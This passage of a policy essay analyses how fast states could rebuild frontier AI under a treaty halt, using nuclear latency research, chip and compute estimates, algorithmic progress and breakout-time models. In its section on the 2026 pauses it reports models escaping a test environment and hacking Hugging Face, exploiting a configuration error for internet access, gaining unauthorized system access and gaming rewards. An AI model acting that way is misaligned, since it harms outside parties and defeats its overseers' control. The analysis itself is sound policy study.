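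Müller instead objects that virtual arsenals would employ "arsenal-keepers", whose institutions would have an interest in preventing final abolition, and that the arsenals would keep alive the belief that nuclear war could come at any time. He would accept such arsenals only as a temporary stage. O'Hanlon argues for permanently keeping the option to rebuild, because nobody knows enough about the future to rule out needing it. Müller is probably right about the institutions. But closing them would still leave the incidental capacity, and Sagan points out that the former nuclear powers would remain "more latent" than everyone else because of their expertise and experience.

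### What happened to countries that could build a bomb

Nobody can observe a world that has given up nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann studies the closest thing to it, countries with nuclear latency, which have the technical capacity to build the bomb but haven't done so. He and his collaborators identified about 250 plants in 33 countries that enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which is the hardest part of making a weapon.

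Leaders of some of these countries clearly thought the capacity was useful. A secret Brazilian document from 1978 said the capacity increased the country's bargaining power. Before North Korea tested a weapon, its officials showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a jar of plutonium and told him he had now seen their deterrent.

Fuhrmann describes three ways latency might deter an opponent. A country can threaten to build weapons if provoked, threaten to build them and then use them, or leave others unsure whether it already has some. He argues that none of these is likely to work unless the country has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, the stakes are high, and others believe it isn't already rushing to build a bomb.

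One of his tests covers pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010. He measured how similarly each pair voted at the United Nations, then compared the changes after one country became latent with the changes in comparable pairs. When the latent country showed restraint, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar over at least the first six years. When it was racing to build weapons, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar. Restrained latent countries also had fewer international crises and discouraged their rivals from building nuclear weapons. Countries that were racing faced a significant risk of preventive attack, and their programmes led to arms races.

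The finding about rivals' weapons programmes is the most relevant to a treaty, since UN votes measure influence more than deterrence. But the results depend on restraint, which is hard to measure. Fuhrmann coded what each latent country was doing, whereas deterrence depends on what others thought it was doing, and he says that even officials in one government may disagree about this. He therefore treats the statistics as secondary to his case studies. In a bad crisis, governments would also be likely to suspect each other of racing, so the less favourable results might apply to weaponless deterrence just when it mattered most.

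Mehta and Whitlark, however, conclude in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between a state's latency and whether other countries started militarized disputes with it. Latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. Part of the disagreement may arise because Fuhrmann separates restrained programmes from racing ones, since a benefit for some countries and a harm for others could roughly cancel out in an average. The choice of measures matters too. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, warned that even the most sophisticated studies had often measured nuclear capability in misleading ways.

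Bargaining with latency has also had mixed results. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that a country trying to win concessions from Washington by threatening to build a bomb can have too little or too much capacity to build one. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) finds that some states won concessions from superpowers this way, but many others tried and failed.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, find that states are more likely to attack when they think the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and that they will do so despite serious downsides for themselves. Parties to an abolition treaty would have to worry about such attacks, because a country that began to rebuild in response to a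 cheater might look just as threatening as the cheater.

All these latent countries existed alongside others that had nuclear weapons, and many of them were American allies. Fuhrmann says only that his findings give "some reason to believe" that disarmed countries could still deter one another, which seems about right. The evidence suggests that the ability to build a weapon can influence other governments, but it doesn't show whether it would stop a major power that had decided to cheat.

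### Agreeing in advance how to rebuild

The parties might avoid some of the danger by agreeing in advance when they could rebuild and how far. Schelling's crash "rearmament agreement", a joint rearmament under inspection, would limit how far they rebuild by having each side stop at a small deterrent force.

Schelling also imagines former nuclear powers making it known that they would promptly rearm if they saw any evidence of another country rearming. This is close to Schell's weaponless deterrence. But Schelling adds that they could respond by rushing to get a weapon to use against the enemy's nuclear facilities. An agreed ceiling wouldn't entirely remove that possibility, but it would give both sides a level at which to stop rearming.

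O'Hanlon supports abolition only if the treaty includes a way to end it. Under his proposal, a country could rebuild if another state directly violated the treaty or developed an exceptionally lethal biological weapon. He suggests that genocide with conventional weapons might also justify rebuilding. A government that suspected a secret bomb programme could take its intelligence to the UN Security Council before the bomb was finished, and strong suspicion might be enough for it to rebuild.

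The United States would keep access to dormant facilities, perhaps at Los Alamos, so that a new team could build a modest number of warheads within months. Other countries could do the same. Unlike Mazarr, O'Hanlon doesn't want anyone to keep nuclear material at hand. He says plans for rebuilding should be fairly robust, but the facilities and materials shouldn't be.

O'Hanlon also wants the United States to announce that in an extreme case it would rebuild even if the Security Council refused permission. This is understandable, since China and Russia can veto the Council's decisions and either might be the suspected cheater. But if every major power reserved the same right, the rules would do little to prevent a race based on a false alarm. They would probably work better if they combined O'Hanlon's list of reasons to start rebuilding with Schelling's agreed place to stop.

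### What a deep limit on AI would need

Under the MIRI draft, most of the ability to rebuild would be incidental in Ford's sense. Chips and engineers would remain because people would still be running permitted models. A government could make this capacity deliberate by naming a team, reserving chips for it and writing a plan.

Deterring AI cheating this way faces two problems besides the practical ones. Governments want better AI for many reasons besides matching their rivals, including economic growth and medical research, so B could be very large. And the fear of losing control of superintelligence, which discourages a race, also makes it hard to believe a promise to answer one dangerous project with another. A promise to rebuild only to the old frontier would be easier to believe, but it might not be enough against a cheater that had gone further.

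If governments tried it anyway, they would need the following conditions.

The parties would need to be able to rebuild at roughly the same speed. Otherwise, the faster one could cheat and stay unrivaled for a long time, and its threat to rebuild would be much more frightening than the slower one's.

To deter cheating, the ability to rebuild has to survive an attack. The draft gathers large clusters into monitored buildings, which makes them easier to inspect but also easier to attack. An attacker who knew the addresses could target the power supply or the network as well as the chips. Each party would therefore want enough sites that it could still respond after losing a few, and the inspectors would have to keep track of all of them.

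A cheater is deterred only if it expects others to notice. The others also need to be able to tell that a reply is a response to cheating, and that it stops where it should. Schelling observes that strategists have wanted preparations in a crisis to be either so discreet that they alarm nobody or so visible that everyone can see when they aren't happening. For AI, visibility looks safer, because a hidden reply would be hard to tell from cheating. Ford warns that even drills for rebuilding nuclear weapons might look like the real thing and start a race, especially if held when tensions were high. A team practising a large training run would carry the same risk.

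Rebuilding needs to be slow enough for governments to discover a false alarm and call off their response. A large site could pass the draft's training ceiling within hours, perhaps before an international council could meet. A run of a hundred times the ceiling would take weeks, which leaves some time to talk. But slower rebuilding also gives a real cheater longer to use its lead. The parties could ease this tradeoff by agreeing to restart in stages, with inspectors present, and to continue only if the evidence of cheating held up.

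## Civilian chips and researchers as a base for rebuilding

Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep running existing models to answer customers' requests, which is called inference. Inference mostly uses the same chips, buildings and electricity as training, and many of the same staff. Unlike Germany's army under Versailles, which had to practise with wooden gun barrels, AI companies under a training ban would keep their working equipment and earn money from it.

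Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips still exist, a country might break out before others could stop it. If the parties got rid of the chips and the industry that makes them, they write, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They still propose keeping the chips, as a compromise between what would work best and what governments might accept.

### How much computing power is installed

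The research organisation Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six.

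The first two columns of figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column shows how long half of each developer's chips would take to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at the working speed assumed earlier.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Time for half the chips to do 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 3.3 days |
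| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.7 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 4.9 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5.8 days |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 9.4 days |

Half is about right for OpenAI, which in 2025 split its computing power roughly evenly between serving customers and research, including training. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. The chips that serve OpenAI's customers could therefore repeat a large training run several times a month, if they were all in one place.

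Civilian chips are spread over many sites, so the largest single clusters may be a better guide to rebuilding capacity than the total. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, used by Anthropic, had about 500,000 H100 equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis has about 300,000, enough for 10^26 FLOP in ten days, and the company was aiming for around 1.4 million at Colossus 2. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so one developer's training cluster can go to a competitor by contract.

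The five developers had only about 38 per cent of the chips that were probably running. The rest were used by cloud customers and smaller developers, or for other kinds of AI. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips for large models that choose what people see on Instagram and have the same general design as a chatbot. A treaty that shut down the five developers would still leave most of the world's AI chips in use. A government that wanted to redirect them might need to deal with only a few owners, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the total by Epoch AI's count.

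### Turning the equipment back to training

When a model answers a question, its weights stay fixed and a small group of chips can do the work alone. In training, many groups work on different data and must exchange their changes to the weights after every step. Scher (2025) suggests in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips, which would hardly affect answering questions but would make training across groups very inefficient. Scher adds that the limits might fail if engineers get better at training over slow connections.

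A government that expelled the inspectors would have to restore the fast connections. If the cables were still in place and only settings limited their speed, this might take hours or days. If the cables were gone, the work would be more like installing a new cluster. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware working, and by late 2025 it said it needed only weeks. Recabling an existing site shouldn't take longer than that, provided the parts are in stock.

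Some civilian chips would be poorly suited to training. Training requires a chip to calculate how each weight should change while holding many intermediate results in memory. A chip designed only for fast inference, which means running a trained model, may lack the memory or the right number formats. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that chips from Groq, which makes chips of this kind, are becoming established in fast inference while Nvidia keeps the general market.

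Even chips that can only serve models would be useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Generating the attempts is inference, so a state could do it on serving chips and use a smaller number of general chips to update the weights. Replacing Nvidia's chips with serving-only ones would therefore slow pretraining, the long first stage of training, more than it would slow reinforcement learning.

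The electricity that powers civilian AI could be redirected to rebuilding almost immediately. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of that many chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Building that much supply from scratch would take years, but the data centers that serve civilian AI already have it.

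Chip factories would matter little in a crisis of a few weeks, because an advanced chip takes months to make, but they would matter much more in a long halt. MIRI points out that chips break down with use and become obsolete, so countries outside the agreement, cut off from new supplies, would slowly lose their stock. Members could keep buying replacements for permitted work. Scher guesses that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, and these sales would give their owners a reason to keep them open.

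Waiting for chips to wear out would be a slow way to disarm. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the half of OpenAI's compute that serves users would shrink from about 870,000 H100 equivalents to 300,000 in ten years. It could still do 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

Training code and data are files, so they are easy to keep, and serving customers produces new data that might be useful later. Keeping them working is harder. Code written for one generation of chips needs changes for the next, and reinforcement learning depends on large collections of practice tasks, called environments, which often have faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how in April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month while it overhauled the system, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments.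 The people doing this work had built the environments recently, so a new team using the same files ten years later would probably need longer.

### What the pauses of 2026 show about restarting

Several companies stopped some of their training in 2026 and then restarted it. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused the research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided job by job which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

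OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement-learning run paused for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research and customer services had otherwise continued.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October,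 11 days after the pause began.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer, after its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for human review or better monitoring software.

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the main reasons were to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

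Safety work seems to have determined how long the completed pauses lasted. OpenAI waited until it had isolated its systems and improved its monitoring, and nothing it published suggests that restarting the chips was hard. An earlier episode at Anthropic is better evidence of the technical difficulty. In February the company noticed a model learning to game its rewards, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved state. A government in a hurry could skip most of the safety work and restart sooner than these companies did, but it would still have to finish the training run before it had rebuilt anything.

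These pauses are weak evidence about a halt of several years, because the companies kept their staff, chips and code, stopped only part of the work and always meant to resume. They also had strong reasons to resume quickly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its August measures days after Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei called his own six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that his essay announcing the delay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

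The pauses are therefore most informative about the first months of a deep limit. If a crisis came then, training could probably restart within days or weeks. After ten years, owners might have rearranged the clusters for serving models, and many of the people who had run the training jobs would be doing other work.

### How long the skills would last

Scher and colleagues think that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their draft restricts. That is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them, but also few enough that a small number of departures could matter. MIRI worries that even a few researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement would add disproportionately to its capabilities.

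The draft would therefore forbid citizens of member states from helping with banned research anywhere, so a researcher could face arrest for work done abroad. MIRI also wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting dangerous countries. It wants former AI developers to be paid to do safer research, partly so that a rogue state would have to pay more to hire them.

These measures would keep researchers at home, where their own government could call on them. A programme of safer research might preserve much of the mobilization base, rather as Seeckt's small army preserved Germany's officers. The parallel would be closest for AI safety research, which uses many of the same skills as the halted work and which the halt is meant to allow time for.

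In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It set conditions for each team to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. During the delay that began in November, it moved dozens more engineers from improving the models' capabilities to safety work, with over 100 other employees to follow. After a few months away, these employees could presumably return to their old work without much retraining.

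A decade away from large training runs could erode researchers' skills. Running a job on 100,000 chips takes practical judgment that people learn mostly by doing it, such as how to tell whether a sudden change in the results comes from a faulty chip or bad data. The MIRI draft would allow some practice, but only on runs up to a hundredth the size of a 10^26 run. There is little direct evidence on how fast these skills fade. Two or three years away might do little damage, but twenty would probably do a lot because many experienced people would have retired.

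### Whether AI could replace the missing researchers

Existing models might make up for some of the lost experience. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei says that current models can't yet create their successors without human involvement and understanding, but might be able to soon. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build later ones, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90.

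The METR result comes from a company full of experts, so it doesn't show that beginners with the same models could run a frontier project. In a long halt, though, AI has one advantage over human experts because it doesn't retire or forget. Fifteen years after signing, a model that had stayed in commercial use throughout would still contain the published methods of its time, which are roughly the ones a state would need to get back to the old frontier. If the company had also kept its private code and records, the model could use them to train new engineers.

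Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft that governments would stop before anyone had trained a model able to automate much of AI development. If such a model already existed, they say, governments would have to control inference as well as training, using more invasive measures. If Amodei is right about how close such a model is, a treaty signed a few years from now might have to restrict what customers can ask a model to do.

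## How stored models and better algorithms shorten rebuilding

A state with its chips and researchers in place could skip training if it had kept the weights of its old model. If it had deleted them, it would need to train again, but better methods discovered since then could make the new run much shorter than the old one.

### Why weights are harder to give up than warheads

Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a file of model weights, which anyone can copy for almost nothing and anyone with enough chips can use immediately. A weapon blueprint is just as easy to copy, but it is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which nobody can copy.

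Model weights are also small. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett adds that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

Inspectors who watch a country dismantle one of its ten warheads know that nine are left, but if they watch it delete one copy of a model, they can't tell how many copies remain. Ordinary training leaves many copies, on different chips and in saved states, and even perfect logs might not account for all of them. Someone could reconstruct the weights from signals that leak out of the hardware, and Barnett thinks the developer could do this much more easily than a thief. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government that had deleted every copy might therefore be unable to prove it.

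A treaty would also take much longer to come into effect than a file takes to copy. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training ceilings as the MIRI draft and gives governments 120 days to move their large clusters to declared sites. It also treats separate machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, copying a terabyte takes about five minutes.

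Old weights can also become more useful over time, because people may later find better ways to post-train them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that a single post-training improvement has usually matched the gain from using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. The annotated treaty counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so a state that kept an old model could legally improve it somewhat within the post-training ceiling, as long as the treaty's research restrictions didn't cover the methods.

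### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish their weights, and governments can't recall them, even by agreement. Governments could ban new releases and make websites remove the old ones, but thousands of people would already have copies. Barnett thinks authorities might stop the spread if a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, though they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. Anyone with a copy could also run it on a cluster too small to be monitored under the MIRI draft.

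Deep limits therefore can't reduce capability below the level that published weights provide. These weights don't give any party a lead, because its rivals can download the same file. Private weights are more dangerous in a crisis, since a state that had secretly kept them could restore a model that others had given up. The added danger depends on the gap between the best private model and the best published one at signing. Deleting the private weights would achieve little if the gap was small, but a large gap would give the parties a strong reason to suspect each other of keeping them.

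Published models would also help a state that had to train again. In distillation, engineers train a new model on the outputs of an existing one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. Distillation is mainly a way to match an existing model using less compute, so a state that wanted to go beyond the best published model would need more than distillation.

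### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If this compute falls threefold a year, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. Much of the fall may come from better training data, so Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress".

For some time, the standard estimate was that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) based this estimate on over 200 measurements of how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The method assumed that all developers had equally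 good software at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, now calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that the true rate could be much slower or faster.

A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), gives a higher estimate of progress from better methods, about sixfold a year. It puts 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and credits better methods with the rest of the improvement at the frontier. The estimate depends heavily on the family, with central values of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

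*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis MIRI published in December 2025, estimates how quickly the training run needed to match an existing capability shrinks. For a range of scores on a benchmark index, it identifies the smallest training run that had achieved each score by a given date. Between 2023 and 2025, the size of that run fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or nearly 60 by a weighted average. Estimates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year.

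Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that such a spread shows the method is unreliable. He added that developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests. Still, he agreed that threefold is too low an estimate for catch-up. He predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026. MIRI's overall guess for catch-up is twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

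More recent work hasn't narrowed the range much. In 2026 Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5 a year, but it focuses on how fast the compute needed to run a model falls, which matters more for how many copies a state could use.

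The catch-up rate seems the most relevant to reconstitution, because a state returning to the old frontier would be trying to match what had existed before. But catch-up is fast partly because developers can train new models on the outputs of stronger ones. A state that had really deleted its best models would lose much of this advantage, so the highest estimates probably don't apply to it.

### What would happen to progress under a halt

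Nobody has measured algorithmic progress during a halt. All these estimates come from years when the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. If bigger runs caused much of the progress, a ceiling on training would slow it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. The changes they tested explained less than a tenfold gain at that scale, and they estimate that others from the literature would add less than another tenfold.

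Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. If they are right, much of the measured progress came from old discoveries helping more as companies spent more on compute, and a ceiling on compute would stop progress of that kind. The evidence is thin, however, because their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP and they extrapolated the results to 10^23.

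*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the most important advances tended to depend on large amounts of compute, and that they had no effect on a small model or made it slightly worse. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they estimate that AI that can reliably do month-long tasks will arrive seven years later than a simple trend suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), however, notes that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might still get steadily better at using small training runs, as academic laboratories do now.

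The best evidence that algorithmic progress would continue under compute limits comes from Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half would still have been possible under either a limit of eight H100s per developer or a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP wouldn't have prevented the discovery of the transformer, because the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in 28 hours.

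Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to check that a method works in large models. The compute used to develop innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter that needed almost none. If that growth continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP. Small experiments may therefore become less productive than they were in 2017.

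The two sets of findings are compatible. Researchers limited to small runs could invent promising methods without being able to tell which ones worked at scale. Progress might then look slow during a halt and jump soon after it ended, when a government with 200,000 chips could test all of them at scale. Some of the methods would fail, and testing those would take time.

A ban on research as well as large training runs would slow progress further, but companies would keep what they already know. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is proprietary. Some governments could therefore start rebuilding with better methods than the published ones.

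AI models might also do some of the research. Tadepalli simulated AI progress with compute and the number of human researchers held fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations, though he says this figure isn't a probability. His model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a deep limit would restrict, so progress under an enforced halt would probably be slower than his results suggest.

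### Five years without a frontier run

Suppose that the best model before the treaty took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years

compute needed = 5 × 10^26 / *r*^*t*

The table applies this to a five-year halt. The third column assumes 200,000 H100s, each running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as before. The last column shows how long it would be until a state could reproduce the old model without exceeding the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

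| Yearly fall in compute needed (assumed) | FLOP needed after five years | Time on 200,000 chips | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 | 72 days | never |
| 1.5-fold | 6.6 × 10^25 | 9.5 days | 15 |
| Threefold | 2 × 10^24 | 7 hours | 5.7 |
| Sixfold | 6.4 × 10^22 | 13 minutes | 3.5 |

The sixfold row is hard to believe over five years, especially under a halt. A rate of 1.5 seems a reasonable guess if the research restrictions mostly work, and three if they mostly fail or a government runs a good secret programme. At 1.5 the ceiling holds for about 15 years, but at three the parties would have to start lowering it before the sixth year.

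Scher and colleagues propose letting the parties change the thresholds for this reason. Lower thresholds would eventually prohibit models that had been legal to train, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters, so the agreement would probably become more unpopular over time.

### A rebuilding schedule for AI

The table below is a schedule like Schelling's for nuclear weapons, but for a state that wants to get back to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model. The times for the main training run follow from the formula. The other times, the size of the model and the number of chips are assumptions chosen for illustration.

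| | Chips and weights kept | Chips kept, weights deleted | Chips destroyed, weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the chips ready (assumed) | 1 day | 14 days | 365 days |
| Main training run (calculated) | none | 72 days | 72 days |
| Post-training and failed attempts (assumed) | none | 30 days | 30 days |
| **Total at the start of the halt** | **1 day** | **116 days** | **467 days** |
| Total after five years at 1.5-fold progress | 1 day | 54 days | 405 days |
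| Total after five years at threefold progress | 1 day | 44 days | 395 days |

The one-year estimate for replacing destroyed chips assumes that factories still make other advanced chips and could switch back to AI chips. If the parties had also closed the factories, Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more would be a better guide.

For a state that kept its chips, better algorithms have a limited effect on total rebuilding time. They can cut the training run from 72 days to a few hours, but people still have to connect the equipment, fix mistakes and do the post-training. If those steps took three months instead of six weeks, the state would need at least three months however good its algorithms were.

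Algorithmic progress matters much more when chips are scarce. Suppose a state destroyed 199,000 of its chips and hid the other 1,000. At first, repeating the old training run on the hidden chips would take 40 years. After five years of algorithmic progress, it would take about five years if efficiency had improved 1.5-fold a year, but only 60 days if it had improved threefold a year. In the threefold case, with the same allowance for the other steps, the state could have its model back in about 104 days, much sooner than if it waited for new chips. Destroying nearly all the chips would therefore delay rebuilding a lot early in a halt, but possibly not much later on.

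Schelling's schedule also covers quantity, which here is the number of copies of a model that can run. If one copy needs 16 H100s, 200,000 chips can run 12,500 copies, while 1,000 chips can run only 62. Sixty-two copies might be enough for a few research projects but not for work across a whole army or economy. If models became 2.5 times more efficient each year, which is Tadepalli's rate, both numbers would grow about 100-fold in five years, though a halt would presumably slow this kind of progress too.

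A state that gets its old model back in a day gains no lead if everyone else still has a similar one, as they would under the MIRI draft. To gain a lead, it would have to train a more capable model. With the algorithms available at the start of the halt, a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute used for the old model, would take 200,000 chips about two years. After five years, the run would take 95 days if algorithms had improved 1.5-fold a year, or three days if they had improved threefold a year. Even a state that had kept everything would therefore still depend on better algorithms to get ahead.

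In a crisis, each government would have to guess how quickly its rival could rebuild. Since nobody can prove that they have deleted a model, a cautious government would assume that its rival could restore one in a day, even if the rival had deleted every copy and needed 116 days to rebuild. Destroying chips in front of inspectors would be more convincing, though the rival would still have to show that it hadn't hidden a thousand more.

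## How much time a country has to answer a secret advance

A government that needs 116 days to get its old model back can afford to learn of a rival's cheating a year before it matters, but not a month before. Its safety depends on the response window, the time within which it can still answer a secret advance before the advance gives the rival a decisive lead. Three delays have to fit inside that window:

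time to detect + time to decide + time to restart < response window

Late detection may be worth very little. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that inspectors who discover a forbidden run after someone has finished and copied the model provide information but no warning.

### Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal

Nuclear negotiators use a similar measure called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb (roughly 25 kilograms enriched to 90 per cent). The Arms Control Association (2024) estimates that Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the talks on the 2015 nuclear deal. The deal limited Iran's enrichment equipment and uranium stock so that, for at least ten years, Iran would have needed a year or more at its declared sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons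 Production* (2026).

The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that supporters of the Iran nuclear deal saw its one-year breakout time as a buffer that gave other countries time to respond, while critics complained that it was only a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, later told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days, as reported in International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*. A week of detection and debate would take up more than half of that time, compared with a small fraction of a year.

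Breakout time is the time needed to reach a fixed amount, the 25 kilograms, whereas how far a secret AI programme must get depends on what the other side has. In the simplest case, the cheater starts behind and the danger begins when it overtakes the other side, so the response window is the time the cheater needs to catch up.

### How long a lead lasts once the leader stops

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long a country has to respond when another secretly breaks a pause in AI development. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both agree to stop making their models more capable and to continue safety research. The follower then secretly resumes capability work while the leader stays paused.

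The follower can advance through its own research, at a speed *a*, or by learning from the leader, which economists call diffusion. In AI, diffusion includes using published methods, training on the outputs of the leader's models and stealing the leader's secrets. An article in Lawfare gives the example of the transformer, which Google published in 2017 and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used to overtake Google.

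Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, it therefore shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month. Solving for the moment when it reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀ / *a*

Here *G*₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at that moment. If *u* is 3.9 and δ is about 13 per cent a month, T* is 12 months, twice the follower's original lag.

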